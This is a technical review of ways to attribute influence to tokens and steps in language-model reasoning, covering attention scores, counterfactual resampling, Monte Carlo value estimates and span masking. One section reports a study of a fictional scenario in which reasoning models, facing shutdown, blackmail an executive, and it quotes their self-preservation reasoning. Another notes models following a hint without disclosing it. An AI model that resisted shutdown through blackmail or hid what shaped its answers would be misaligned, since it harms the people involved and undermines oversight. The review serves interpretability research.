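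Position affects attention scores even when no token matters more than another. Suppose every token in a 200-token sequence spreads its attention evenly over all positions up to its own. Token 10 then receives an average of 0.0155 from later tokens and token 190 receives 0.0051, because tokens near the end divide their attention among more positions. Real attention is often concentrated on recent text, which has the opposite effect and raises the scores of later tokens. Li, Dong and colleagues observe that high-FAI tokens become denser towards the final answer and interpret this as the model consolidating its earlier reasoning. But in that analysis the average runs from each token to the end of the response. Near the end it covers only close neighbours, which may attend strongly to any recent token.

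The problem is clearer in a score for whole reasoning steps. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by summing the attention it receives from all steps at least four places later. In a response of 35 steps, the sum has 27 terms for step 5 and two for step 30. The paper also reports that disrupting attention to a step hurts accuracy more when the step comes early. High scores could therefore go with large effects simply because early steps tend to have both.

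Correcting a score for position can even reverse a finding. Raw attention entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of visible positions, which is 4.6 for 100 positions and 8.5 for 5,000. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* divides the entropy by this limit. With the normalised score, low-entropy tokens attend slightly farther back than high-entropy tokens, but with the raw score the order is reversed.

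Response length can distort the correlation when an analysis pools tokens from many responses. For example, four tokens from a short, easy response might have scores of (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), and four from a long, hard one might have (5,5), (5,6), (6,5) and (6,6). The two scores are uncorrelated within each response, but they correlate at 0.94 across all eight tokens, only because both are higher in the long response. Ranking tokens within each response removes this effect.

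Token frequency could similarly make entropy and FAI agree. Common words such as "the" are usually predictable, and later tokens may attend to them only weakly, so both scores might merely be separating common words from rare ones. A stricter test would check whether the scores still agree across occurrences of the same word.

Agreement that comes from shared computation is harder to remove. Entropy and image dependence both use the model's prediction from the clean image, and both are close to zero where the model is certain with or without the noise. If half the tokens in a response were like this, both top fifths would fall in the other half, and the chance overlap would be 40% instead of 20%. The observed 59% would then score only 0.32 on the corrected scale. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* has a more extreme example. Under every version of attention entropy tested, low-entropy tokens reach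 a given share of attention in fewer positions, which is close to restating what low attention entropy means.

### Shuffling, matching and partial correlation

A shuffled baseline keeps one score in place, reorders the other at random and measures how much agreement remains. This accounts for the number of peaks in each score. But a complete shuffle also destroys any link to position, word identity and the spacing of peaks, so each of these can produce agreement above the baseline. WAAD and FAI, for example, may agree only because both respond to phrase boundaries. Moving FAI peaks only among tokens equally far from the start of a phrase would test whether WAAD gives any information about those peaks beyond their position in the phrase.

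Matching compares each high-scoring token with a low-scoring one from the same response, at a similar position and preferably with the same word. This controls for several confounders at once but drops every token that has no match.

Partial correlation instead estimates the agreement that remains after subtracting what a third variable predicts:

```
r(x,y | z) = [ r(x,y) − r(x,z) · r(y,z) ] / √( (1 − r(x,z)²) · (1 − r(y,z)²) )
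```

If two scores correlate at 0.42 with each other, and at 0.6 and 0.7 with position, the numerator of their partial correlation is 0.42 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0. Position then accounts for all of the correlation between them. But the formula removes only straight-line relationships, so a score that peaks at both ends of a response would still depend on position after the correction.

None of these methods fully accounts for shared computation, because what the scores have in common is part of each score. Accounting for it fully requires a reference obtained in a different way.

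### People, content and counterfactual labels

Human judgement is one such reference, but people are bad at identifying influence. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed single sentences from the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and had the model rewrite a later sentence without random sampling. They counted a removed sentence as influential if the later sentence changed in meaning. Eighty people then answered 50 questions, each asking which of four sentences was the influential one. They were right 29% of the time, against 25% by guessing. Their accuracy was 38% for DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 21% for Qwen3-32B's. On the 25 questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular answer was right about 40% of the time.

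The criterion partly explains the poor results. In one problem, removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changed the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" into one beginning "So first, maybe I should find". The study counts this change as influence, though the model may well have reached the same total either way. People might be better at judging which steps the final answer needs. Still, agreement with human labels can't by itself show that a score measures influence.

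Examples in which high-scoring steps look important are even weaker evidence for a score. Liu and colleagues plot one response and note that most of its high-scoring steps involve planning or self-verification, such as "Wait, let me verify that". Li, Dong and colleagues illustrate FAI with the problem that had the shortest correct response, which they chose to keep the plots readable. Neither illustration includes a count of the low-scoring steps that would look just as important to a reader who couldn't see the scores. A step that looks important may also be what *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls "decorative", meaning that it has minimal causal effect on the answer. A reader can't tell this from the step's wording.

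Li, Kang and colleagues used a more demanding reference. In 500 correct responses, they replaced each token with the model's second choice, let the model finish without randomness and recorded whether the answer became wrong. They then ranked the tokens by several scores and checked how many of those whose replacement had made the answer wrong were near the top. At every cutoff, rankings based on masking or gradients included more of these tokens than the ranking based on entropy.

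This is good evidence that entropy is a poor guide to influence, but the comparison favors the masking score, which resembles the reference because it is also computed by replacing a token and measuring the effect on the answer. Where the model is nearly certain of a token, its second choice is often a mistake, so the test would mark "180" in the egg problem as decisive even though the model has almost no room to learn there. The test measures influence, so it can't show whether entropy identifies tokens where the model has room to learn.

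### From the attention debate to random networks

Interpretability researchers had a similar argument before reasoning models existed. Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers in *Attention is not Explanation* and found that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of leaving the word out. They also constructed very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that adjusting the weights separately for each input doesn't show that a trained model could have produced them. They trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with different attention, and added two baselines, uniform attention and the ordinary variation between training runs. On some tasks uniform attention worked about as well as learned attention,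 so the learned weights could hardly explain much there. On others, a simpler model did worse when given the alternative weights than when given the originals. They argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one wants an explanation to do.

A year earlier, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) had proposed a test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly drove an image classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones and drew the maps again. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps couldn't have been showing what the classifier had learned. Several of them resembled the output of an edge detector, which responds only to the image.

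Newer tools have the same weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) examines sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Automatic ratings of how interpretable these features are can be similar for a trained network and a random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. Their random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, 0.69 against 0.72 at predicting labels from a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at editing the network's behaviour. Editing is an intervention, so tests that go beyond correlation still need a random baseline.

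*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses detected social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, where parts of the model's activity show a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review is positive. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes that error, but it doesn't rule out effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than a random network produces. The paper recommends testing against several alternatives, including networks with one block of weights reset, partly trained checkpoints and shuffled labels. Twenty random versions are enough for a basic test, because if the real result beats all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

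The baselines in Li, Dong and colleagues' coupling study randomise positions or average over tokens, but leave the trained network unchanged. One could also pass the same 70 responses through a randomly initialised copy of the model and recompute WAAD and FAI. If FAI peaks still followed WAAD peaks about half the time, the rhythm would come from the text and the architecture rather than from anything the model had learned about reasoning. If the pattern disappeared, that would suggest the rhythm was learned, but would not link it to reinforcement learning, because Li, Dong and colleagues measured it in a base model before any reinforcement learning.

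### Rejecting scores and choosing what to test

If score A correlates with score B, and B correlates with influence, A may still not correlate with influence. When both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between A and influence can lie anywhere from −0.28 to 1. So even though FAI peaks tend to follow WAAD peaks, and WAAD peaks tend to have high entropy, this is very weak evidence that FAI finds the tokens that decide the answer. Comparing FAI directly with the results of resampling or forced token changes is much more informative.

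Correlation is better at rejecting specific claims. The correlation of −0.19 rules out the claim that attention entropy and predictive entropy measure the same thing, and the 41% of missed tokens rule out entropy as a substitute for measuring image dependence. A low correlation with measured influence is harder to interpret, because the measurement may be noisy. If two independent measurements of influence correlate at 0.5 with each other, even a perfect score would correlate with either of them at only about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

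The other good use is to decide where to run tests that need more computation. In a 500-token response, masking only the 50 highest-scoring tokens takes a tenth of the computation of masking all of them. The test should also include some randomly drawn low-scoring tokens, because otherwise it can't show what the score misses. Tokens on which two scores disagree are especially worth including. If predictive entropy ranks "Wait" highly and attention entropy ranks "divide" highly, replacing each token and rerunning the solution can show whether the answer depended on either one.

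## Resampling a reasoning step and comparing outcomes

Rerunning a solution after changing part of it tests that part's influence directly, but someone has to choose what replaces the original text. In counterfactual resampling, the model generates the replacement, so it is always something the model might have written anyway. Masking a span, by contrast, leaves a gap that never occurs in the model's own text.

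### From a cut to a score

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied resampling to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 maths problems and chose ten problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. If the outcome is nearly certain, no sentence can change it much. From each chosen problem they took one correct and one incorrect response. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

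The measurement for a sentence S has four steps:

1. Keep everything before S and let the model write 100 continuations. Each starts with a replacement sentence T and ends with an answer.
2. Keep S as well and let the model write another 100 continuations.
3. Convert the sentences to vectors with a small embedding model, and drop the continuations from step 1 in which T is too similar to S.
4. Compare the answers in the remaining continuations with those from step 2.

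The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, summed over the possible answers a:

```
importance(S) = Σ_a  p_replaced(a) · log( p_replaced(a) / p_kept(a) )
```

Suppose the right answer is 19 and the usual mistake is 20. The model answers 19 in 80% of the continuations that keep S and in 30% of those that replace it. The importance of S is then 0.3 × log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × log(0.7/0.2) = 0.58.

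One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the correct answer is 19. The model's chance of answering correctly falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model proposes converting the number to decimal first. Sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the response.

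### Forced answers and plain resampling

An older method, which takes less compute than resampling, interrupts the response and makes the model answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues tried this with 100 forced answers at each sentence, and it failed to detect the importance of sentence 13. That sentence only proposes a calculation, so the model has no new result to report when interrupted there. Forced answering gave the highest scores to sentences that carry out calculations, because results appear there, even when an earlier plan had already made those results inevitable.

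Plain resampling, which skips step 3, lets the model finish its reasoning, but the replacement often repeats the original. In the egg problem, the model writes "180" in 999 cases out of 1,000, so nearly all the continuations from just before that token start with it again. The comparison then shows no effect, even though writing "170" would make the answer wrong. The similarity filter addresses this by counting only replacements that differ, but 100 continuations from that point would yield only 0.1 such replacements on average. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ.

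Plain resampling estimates a step's advantage, which is the better target for a training weight, while comparing the step with a different replacement better describes what the answer depended on. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage. In the egg problem, the advantage is 0.36 for "multiply" and 0.001 for "180", but both score 0.90 when compared with their alternatives ("add" and "170"). Du and colleagues make the same distinction with a strong model that evaluates a logical expression correctly from any point in its reasoning, so none of the sub-results has any advantage even though each is logically necessary.

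According to Zhang, changing how a step is replaced or how the reasoning continues afterward changes the quantity being measured, so a claim that a step is important is incomplete unless it specifies both.

Du and colleagues also object to the KL divergence itself, because it can't show whether a step moved the model towards the right answer or away from it, and it counts shifts among irrelevant answers. Suppose a sentence leaves the model's accuracy at 50% but changes the frequencies of two wrong answers from 40% and 10% to 10% and 40%. The sentence still gets an importance score of 0.42.

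Small samples also inflate the score. Two sets of 100 answers drawn from the same distribution will differ a little by chance, and any difference makes the KL divergence positive. With five equally common answers, a sentence that has no effect scores about 0.04 on average. If only ten replacements pass the filter, it scores roughly 0.22.

### Which sentences scored high

In *Thought Anchors*, a language model sorted reasoning sentences into eight types. Sentences that make a plan, or that express doubt and backtrack, had higher counterfactual importance than sentences that recall facts or carry out calculations. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern. Small-sample inflation probably doesn't explain the ranking, because calculations had fewer differing replacements than plans did, so inflation should have raised the calculations' scores more.

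The similarity filter is a more plausible source of error. An embedding model is likely to give "12 × 15 = 180" and "12 × 15 = 170" nearly identical embeddings, so step 3 would drop the replacement that makes the answer wrong. The cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.8, is the median over all pairs of original and replacement sentences, so about half of all replacements count as different regardless of what they mean. The low scores for calculations may partly result from which changes the filter lets through.

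Du and colleagues, who use no such filter, get a different ranking. They sampled 50 continuations at each step from Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, and called a step consequential if it changed the chance of reaching the response's own final answer by more than 0.1. With the model's reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential in correct responses. In incorrect responses, it was statements of the final answer, the type with the lowest importance in *Thought Anchors*. The main analyses in *Thought Anchors* leave out everything after the model has settled on an answer, and the two studies also differ in model and measure. It is too early to conclude that plans matter more than calculations in general.

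Even from a correct ranking of sentence types, we could infer little about how much a particular sentence matters. Du and colleagues give two steps from one geometry solution that read almost alike. In one, the model suggests it may have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer doesn't change. In the other, it suggests the error may be in the coordinates of point A, finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps from the text did poorly. The best scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurement. Training a model for the task helped considerably with incorrect responses but much less with correct ones. This is a problem for training methods that use a language model's judgement of each step as a proxy for its influence.

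### How far attention agrees

*Thought Anchors* also compares resampling with a proxy that takes less compute. This proxy, the receiver-head score, is the average attention a sentence gets from later sentences, measured in the attention heads that focus most on a few sentences. Plans and expressions of doubt score high on it too. For this comparison, Bogdan and colleagues used resampling to measure how much each sentence changed the chance that later sentences, or similar ones, would appear. In one response, "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the chance of a later decision to recheck every step by 0.32.

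The rank correlation between the attention score and these effects averaged 0.22 and was positive in 18 of the 20 responses, so it is real but weak. If both scores were roughly normally distributed, the top tenth of sentences by attention would contain about 18% of the top tenth by resampling, compared with 10% by chance. The resampling also measured effects on later sentences, not on the final answer.

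In a second test, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. These changes correlated with the resampling effects at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. They consider these correlations substantial because the two methods measure partly different things. If sentence A leads to B and B leads to C, blocking attention to A may barely change C because B is still in the text, whereas resampling from A also captures A's effect through B. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that the blocking test measures changes in the whole distribution of predictions at a position, not the effect on the sentence the model wrote there. Noise in the resampling would also lower the correlations.

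The receiver heads seem to matter for reasoning. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads, chosen for acting as receiver heads, cut accuracy on 32 problems from 64% to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers cut it to 37%. This shows that the heads are useful, but not that the sentences they attend to decide the answer.

Later work has sometimes dropped the distinction. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on making a model's reasoning less useful for training imitators, identifies "thought anchors" by the attention score alone and calls the high-scoring sentences influential. Given the correlation of 0.22, many of those sentences probably aren't influential.

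### Ideas that come back

After a sentence is removed, the model may still introduce the same idea later. If it skips the decimal conversion at sentence 13, it may propose the conversion at sentence 20 and still reach the same answer, 19. Resampling would then give sentence 13 a low score, even though the idea decided the answer.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) correct for this by resampling repeatedly. After replacing the sentence, they search the new continuation for the closest match to the original. If the match is similar enough, they cut the continuation there and resample, repeating this until no similar sentence appears or they reach a limit. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. Their "counterfactual++" importance is the KL divergence between the outcome distributions when the sentence is kept and when nothing similar appears later in the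 continuation.

Macar and colleagues tried this on a fictional scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 responses that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. All types of sentence looked about equally important by the original measure, but planning sentences stood out by the corrected one, and statements of self-preservation such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect (about 0.001 to 0.003). Those statements were also the least resilient, disappearing after one to four rounds. The researchers suggest that they are rationalisations more than causes, but note that a method based only on text can't establish what happens inside the model.

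Read literally, the formula for counterfactual++ importance keeps only finished continuations in which the idea never returns, so it selects on later text. Suppose that after the cut the model takes route X or route Y equally often. The idea returns in 90% of continuations on X and 10% of those on Y. Without the idea, X succeeds 20% of the time and Y 60%. Keeping only the continuations without the idea leaves nine on Y for every one on X, which gives a success rate of 56%. Removing the idea each time it comes up and letting the model continue keeps the routes equally common, which gives 40%. The repeated resampling is close to the second calculation, which better estimates what would happen if the model could never use the idea.

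Macar and colleagues also tested whether the source of a replacement sentence matters. They inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the blackmail responses. Sentences written by hand or taken from other responses hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. The model's next few words did not reflect 24.5% of the handwritten insertions, compared with 11.4% of its own. On maths problems the pattern reversed, and the figures were 9.2% for handwritten insertions and 32.3% for the model's own. Replacements generated by the model are closer to what it would have written, but they don't always have a larger effect on the text that follows.

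Influence can also be spread across so many sentences that none of them scores high. In another experiment, the prompt for a multiple-choice question included a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." The researchers took 40 responses that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it and copied longer and longer portions of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually as the copied portion grew. The reasoning as a whole clearly changed the answer, but few or none of its sentences would be decisive on their own.

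### Continuation estimates as training values

The studies discussed so far use resampling to analyse responses, but *VinePPO* (2024) uses it during training. It computes Monte Carlo value estimates from nine extra continuations at each step of a rollout. These estimates replace PPO's value network and the rest of the algorithm stays the same, so comparing VinePPO with PPO isolates the effect of better credit assignment more cleanly than most training experiments do.

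The paper compared both kinds of estimate with a reference value from 256 continuations per step, using a 7-billion-parameter model on competition maths. An estimate counted as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The sampled estimates were correct 70–90% of the time throughout training, while the value network's accuracy started low and rose to 65%.

This test favours points where the outcome is nearly certain. With nine continuations, the estimated success rate can only be a multiple of 1/9, and the multiples closest to 0.5 are 0.444 and 0.556. Both are more than 0.05 away, so the estimate can never be correct at a point where the policy succeeds exactly half the time. The high accuracy must come mainly from points where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

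Ranking steps is a more relevant test. The policy generated five possible next steps from the same starting point, and each method had to pick the one with the highest reference value. For most of training, the value network did little better than chance, while the sampled estimates consistently did well. The network explained 70–90% of the variance in returns, which is good by the usual standard. It could probably achieve that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, which doesn't help to choose between steps in the same solution.

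Training improved as well. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 46.0% on competition maths with sampled values, against 42.8% with PPO. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, accuracy rose with the number of continuations:

| Method | Continuations per step | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | None (value network) | 18.1% |
| VinePPO | 1 | 19.9% |
| VinePPO | 3 | 21.2% |
| VinePPO | 9 | 23.0% |

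An estimate from a single continuation can only be 0 or 1, yet it outperformed the value network. Its errors are large but average out over many updates, whereas the network's errors are consistently in the same direction. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one. Even so, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the smaller model and two-thirds of the time for the larger.

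The estimates are valid only for the model that writes the continuations, because a step that helps a weak model succeed may make no difference to a strong one. Du and colleagues criticise an earlier method of training process reward models for taking its eight continuations per step from a different model.

### How many rollouts a difference needs

Noisy estimates can be good enough for a method that averages over thousands of updates, but not for a claim about one particular step. If the policy succeeds about half the time and each arm has n rollouts, the standard error of the difference in success rate between the arms is √(0.5/n).

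| Rollouts per arm | Standard error | Two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With 16 rollouts per arm, a measured difference of 0.1 is only about half a standard error. With about 200 per arm, it reaches a cutoff of two standard errors, but a test using that cutoff would still miss a true difference of 0.1 about half the time. Detecting that difference 80% of the time takes about 390 rollouts per arm.

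Sampling 200 continuations at each of 144 sentences produces 28,800 continuations for one response, or about 60 million tokens if the average continuation is half as long as the response. This count already includes the saving from using each batch twice, as the "after" for one sentence and the "before" for the next. Because of this reuse, if a batch's estimate happens to be 0.1 too high, the score of the sentence before it rises by 0.1 and the score of the sentence after it falls by 0.1, which can look like a good step followed by a bad one.

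Testing many steps produces more false positives. In a response with 300 steps, a separate test of each at the 5% level would flag about 15 by chance. Du and colleagues found that only about 2% of steps were consequential in the small model with its reasoning mode off, which would be roughly six of the 300. Most of the flagged steps would therefore be false positives. The highest scores are especially misleading. With 16 rollouts per arm and 100 steps that all have no effect, the largest apparent effect would typically be about 0.44.

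Du and colleagues therefore pool neighboring steps instead of testing each one separately. They assume that the chance of reaching the final answer stays level for a while and then jumps, and they look for the jumps. If the chance stays near 0.52 for 20 steps, all 1,000 continuations from those steps contribute to one estimate. This gives much more statistical power, though it can miss an effect that the next sentence undoes. They also measure the remaining noise by splitting the continuations in half and using one half to predict which steps are labeled consequential based on the other. For correct responses, these predictions scored between 0.51 and 0.64, where 1 is perfect. A new importance score that reached 0.6 against such labels might be doing as well as the noise in the labels allows.

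Averaging over similar sentences is another way to save rollouts. To study how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 responses for each version of a CV and continued only once from each sentence. One continuation gives almost no information about a single sentence, but the average over a cluster of similar sentences can be informative. For one CV, sentences noting that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" answers by 7.5 percentage points. "Therefore, the answer is no" came with a final "no" 99% of the time, so a correlational check would have ranked it near the top, but it had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already settled the answer.

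### When identical runs disagree

Rounding is a source of error in addition to sampling. On ordinary software, two runs with the same model, text and random seeds can give different results. Graphics processors round as they add long lists of numbers, so the order of addition affects the total. That order depends on which other requests are in the batch and on whether the model reads a passage all at once or writes it token by token. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are nearly tied, they can change which one the model picks and all the text after it.

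This matters because resampling studies usually cut the text and feed the first part back in as a new prompt. They assume that this returns the model to the state it was in when it wrote that text. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested the assumption by running the same measurement three times with the same seeds:

- The exact pass resumes from the internal state that the model stored while writing the original response.
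- The replica pass repeats the exact pass.
- The re-feed pass clears the stored state and makes the model read the text again.

The replica floor is the rate at which the exact and replica passes disagree, meaning that repeating the same measurement gives a different result. Only disagreement above this floor can count against re-feeding.

The test used school-level maths problems and included only tokens where the model's top two choices were close. Matteson estimated each token's credit as the success rate after the token the model wrote minus the success rate after the best alternative, using K continuations for each. Two passes disagreed if their estimates fell into different categories of positive, zero or negative. The test excluded tokens for which all three passes gave zero.

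The last two columns of the table concern token selection. Some methods call a token critical if its estimated effect is large, so Matteson selected every token with an effect of at least 0.5 in either direction and compared the sets from different passes. The overlap is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Model and continuations | Re-feed disagrees with exact | Replica floor | Overlap, re-feed | Overlap, replica |
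|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 4 | 33.8% | 15.1% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Same, K = 8 | 35.7% | 10.4% | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Same, K = 16 | 36.8% | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Same, K = 1, no random sampling | 40.2% | 13.8% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B (trained with GRPO), K = 4 | 35.4% | 9.1% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Phi-4-mini, K = 4 | 48.6% | 20.8% | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, K = 4, batch-invariant | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

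Re-feeding raised disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points above a floor of 9 to 23%. Part of this increase arises because a token whose estimate is nonzero only in the re-feed pass counts as a disagreement. Counting only tokens with a nonzero estimate in the exact pass reduces the increase to between 7 and 21 points.

The noise seen under re-feeding mostly cancels when a study averages signed effects over hundreds of tokens. Most disagreements were between zero and a nonzero value, and only 0.5–6.2% of the estimates switched between positive and negative. In the main configuration, the average shift was −0.011, with a confidence interval that included zero.

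Selection by threshold doesn't have this protection. Two sets of 100 tokens share 81 at an overlap of 0.68, and about half at 0.34, the figure for Phi-4-mini. Whenever a token was selected in one run but not the other, at least one of its two estimates was within 1/K of the cutoff, so one continuation ending differently could change whether it was selected. A method that trains only on selected tokens would give such a token full weight in one run and none in the next.

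The last row of the table shows the cause. Matteson reran ten problems, testing 395 tokens, with batch-invariant kernels, which are processor routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. All three passes gave identical results.

Zero disagreement means that the measurement is repeatable, but it can still be inaccurate. All three passes use the same random seeds, so they share the same sampling error. At a point where the policy succeeds half the time, a token with no effect reaches the 0.5 threshold by chance 29% of the time with four continuations per arm, and under 1% of the time with 16. If it does reach the threshold, repeating the measurement with batch-invariant kernels and the same seeds would select it every time. To test whether its critical tokens are really critical, a study also has to repeat the measurement with new seeds. Disagreement between those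 repeats should be higher than Matteson's floor.

Matteson always ran the re-feed pass last and never repeated it, so its variability is unknown. The results cover only near-tied tokens, on one set of problems and one inference engine. The study cost less than $10 in computing time, and Matteson recommends that any study of this kind report a replica floor, which takes one extra batch.

Even averages are reliable only if the effects keep their signs, so that positive and negative errors can cancel. In the example with four continuations per arm, the token's signed effect estimates average zero, but their absolute values average 0.27. KL divergence has the same problem because it can't be negative. A training weight based on the size of a noisy effect would therefore give extra weight to tokens that do nothing, most of all where the policy succeeds about half the time, because the estimates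 are noisiest there.

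## Masking and swapping parts of a response

Unlike resampling, masking takes only one pass through the model per span and involves no sampling, so repeated runs give the same result apart from rounding. However, the model has to process text it would never have generated. Forcing a different token, swapping tokens between two models and altering the image or prompt involve similar compromises.

### Replacing a span with padding

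Khandoga and colleagues split each response into its reasoning and its final answer. A pattern matcher finds up to ten spans in the reasoning, mostly calculations and sentences. The method overwrites one span at a time with the model's padding token, repeated to keep the length the same, and leaves the rest of the text in place. The score is the resulting fall in the log-probability of the answer:

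```
importance(span) = log P(answer | question, full reasoning)
                 − log P(answer | question, reasoning with the span padded out)
```

The paper's worked example is a buffet with 36 dishes. Three contain mango salsa, a sixth of the dishes contain fresh mango, and one contains mango jelly. Oliver avoids mango but can pick it out of two of the fresh-mango dishes, so he can eat 28 dishes. The last column below shows the weights from the paper's conversion, which rescales the scores within a response to between 0.5 and 4.

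| Span | Score | Update weight |
|---|---|---|
| Break down the problem step by step | 387 | 1.92 |
| Total number of dishes: 36 | 172 | 0.85 |
| Dishes with mango salsa: 3 | 211 | 1.04 |
| Fresh mangoes: 1/6 × 36 = 6 dishes | 806 | 4.00 |
| Dishes with mango jelly: 1 | 183 | 0.90 |
| Total mango: 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 dishes | 646 | 3.20 |
| Oliver can pick mango out of: 2 | 148 | 0.73 |
| Final: 36 − 10 + 2 = 28 | 102 | 0.50 |
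| Oliver can eat 28 dishes | 190 | 0.94 |

The two highest scores go to calculations that derive new quantities, and Khandoga and colleagues conclude from this that the method separates critical reasoning from scaffolding. But the opening line, which contains no information about the dishes, scores higher than six of the other eight spans. Its weight is almost four times that of the final subtraction, so in this example the method gives high weight to the kind of filler it was meant to down-weight.

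They say the subtraction scores low because the step is mechanical once the mango count is known. The score could also be low because the next line repeats the answer, so masking either line leaves a copy of 28 in the text. That redundancy makes the top score, 806 for the fresh-mango line, puzzling. With that line padded out, the model can still read "6 + 3 + 1 = 10", "36 − 10 + 2 = 28" and "Oliver can eat 28 dishes", so it still has everything it needs to write 28.

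### Drops of several hundred log units

A fall of 806 in log-probability means that the answer became about 10^350 times less likely. A model that spread its probability evenly over 150,000 possible tokens would lose at most 12 log units per token, so the answer would have to be at least 68 tokens long to lose 806. A model can do worse than this if it assigns high probability to something else, but a loss of hundreds of units on a two-digit number is implausible.

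The scores are large throughout the analysis, which covers 13,737 spans from 1,467 responses to school-level maths problems. Masking lowered the answer's log-probability by more than 50 for about 87% of the spans, and the category the paper labels low importance includes scores up to 50. If masking measured missing information, most spans that restate the question should score near zero, because the question is still in the prompt.

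Stranger still, the log-probability of the answer rose by 633 when a step header was masked, though that header only introduced the calculation of how far someone planned to ride. A probability can't exceed 1, so the log-probability before masking must have been −633 or lower, even though the policy had written that answer itself. If each answer token had a probability of at least 0.01, the answer would have to be at least 138 tokens long.

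The most likely explanations are that the answer spans contain much more than the final number, or that the calculation sums something other than the answer's log-probability. A long answer span would make the score depend partly on how predictable the wording is. An error that multiplied every score by the same constant wouldn't matter, because the rescaling would remove it, but we can't tell from the published figures whether the error was of that kind.

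Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge that models never see padding in the middle of a text during pretraining, so the effect of masking may differ from the effect of missing information. Replacing the same span with a bland sentence of equal length could separate the two. A drop caused by missing information should stay about the same, while a drop caused by the padding should mostly disappear. Masking an equally long piece of filler elsewhere in the response would also give a baseline to subtract.

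### Long spans and wrong answers

Disruption would matter less if it were the same for every span, because rescaling would remove it too. But longer spans score higher. The correlation between length and importance is 0.56, so length accounts for about 31% of the variation. Khandoga and colleagues expected this because longer spans contain more reasoning, but masking them also adds more padding, so disruption could also contribute to their higher scores.

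Length may therefore explain part of the paper's main finding about content. Chains of calculation, in which one equation runs into the next, are usually long, and they appear in 28.3% of the critical spans and 2.5% of the low-importance ones. Comparing them with prose spans of the same length would show how much of this elevenfold difference remains.

The scores were similar for correct and incorrect responses, with average drops of 221 and 235. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the method measures which spans the answer depends on, whether or not the answer is right. Most of the spans (83%) came from incorrect responses, so the analysis of content mostly describes what wrong answers depend on.

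Suppose a rollout for the egg problem correctly computes 12 × 15 = 180 and then adds the 23 broken eggs instead of subtracting them. The wrong answer, 203, depends on the multiplication as much as on the faulty addition, so both can score high. Because the rollout failed, the update then penalizes the correct multiplication with up to four times the usual weight.

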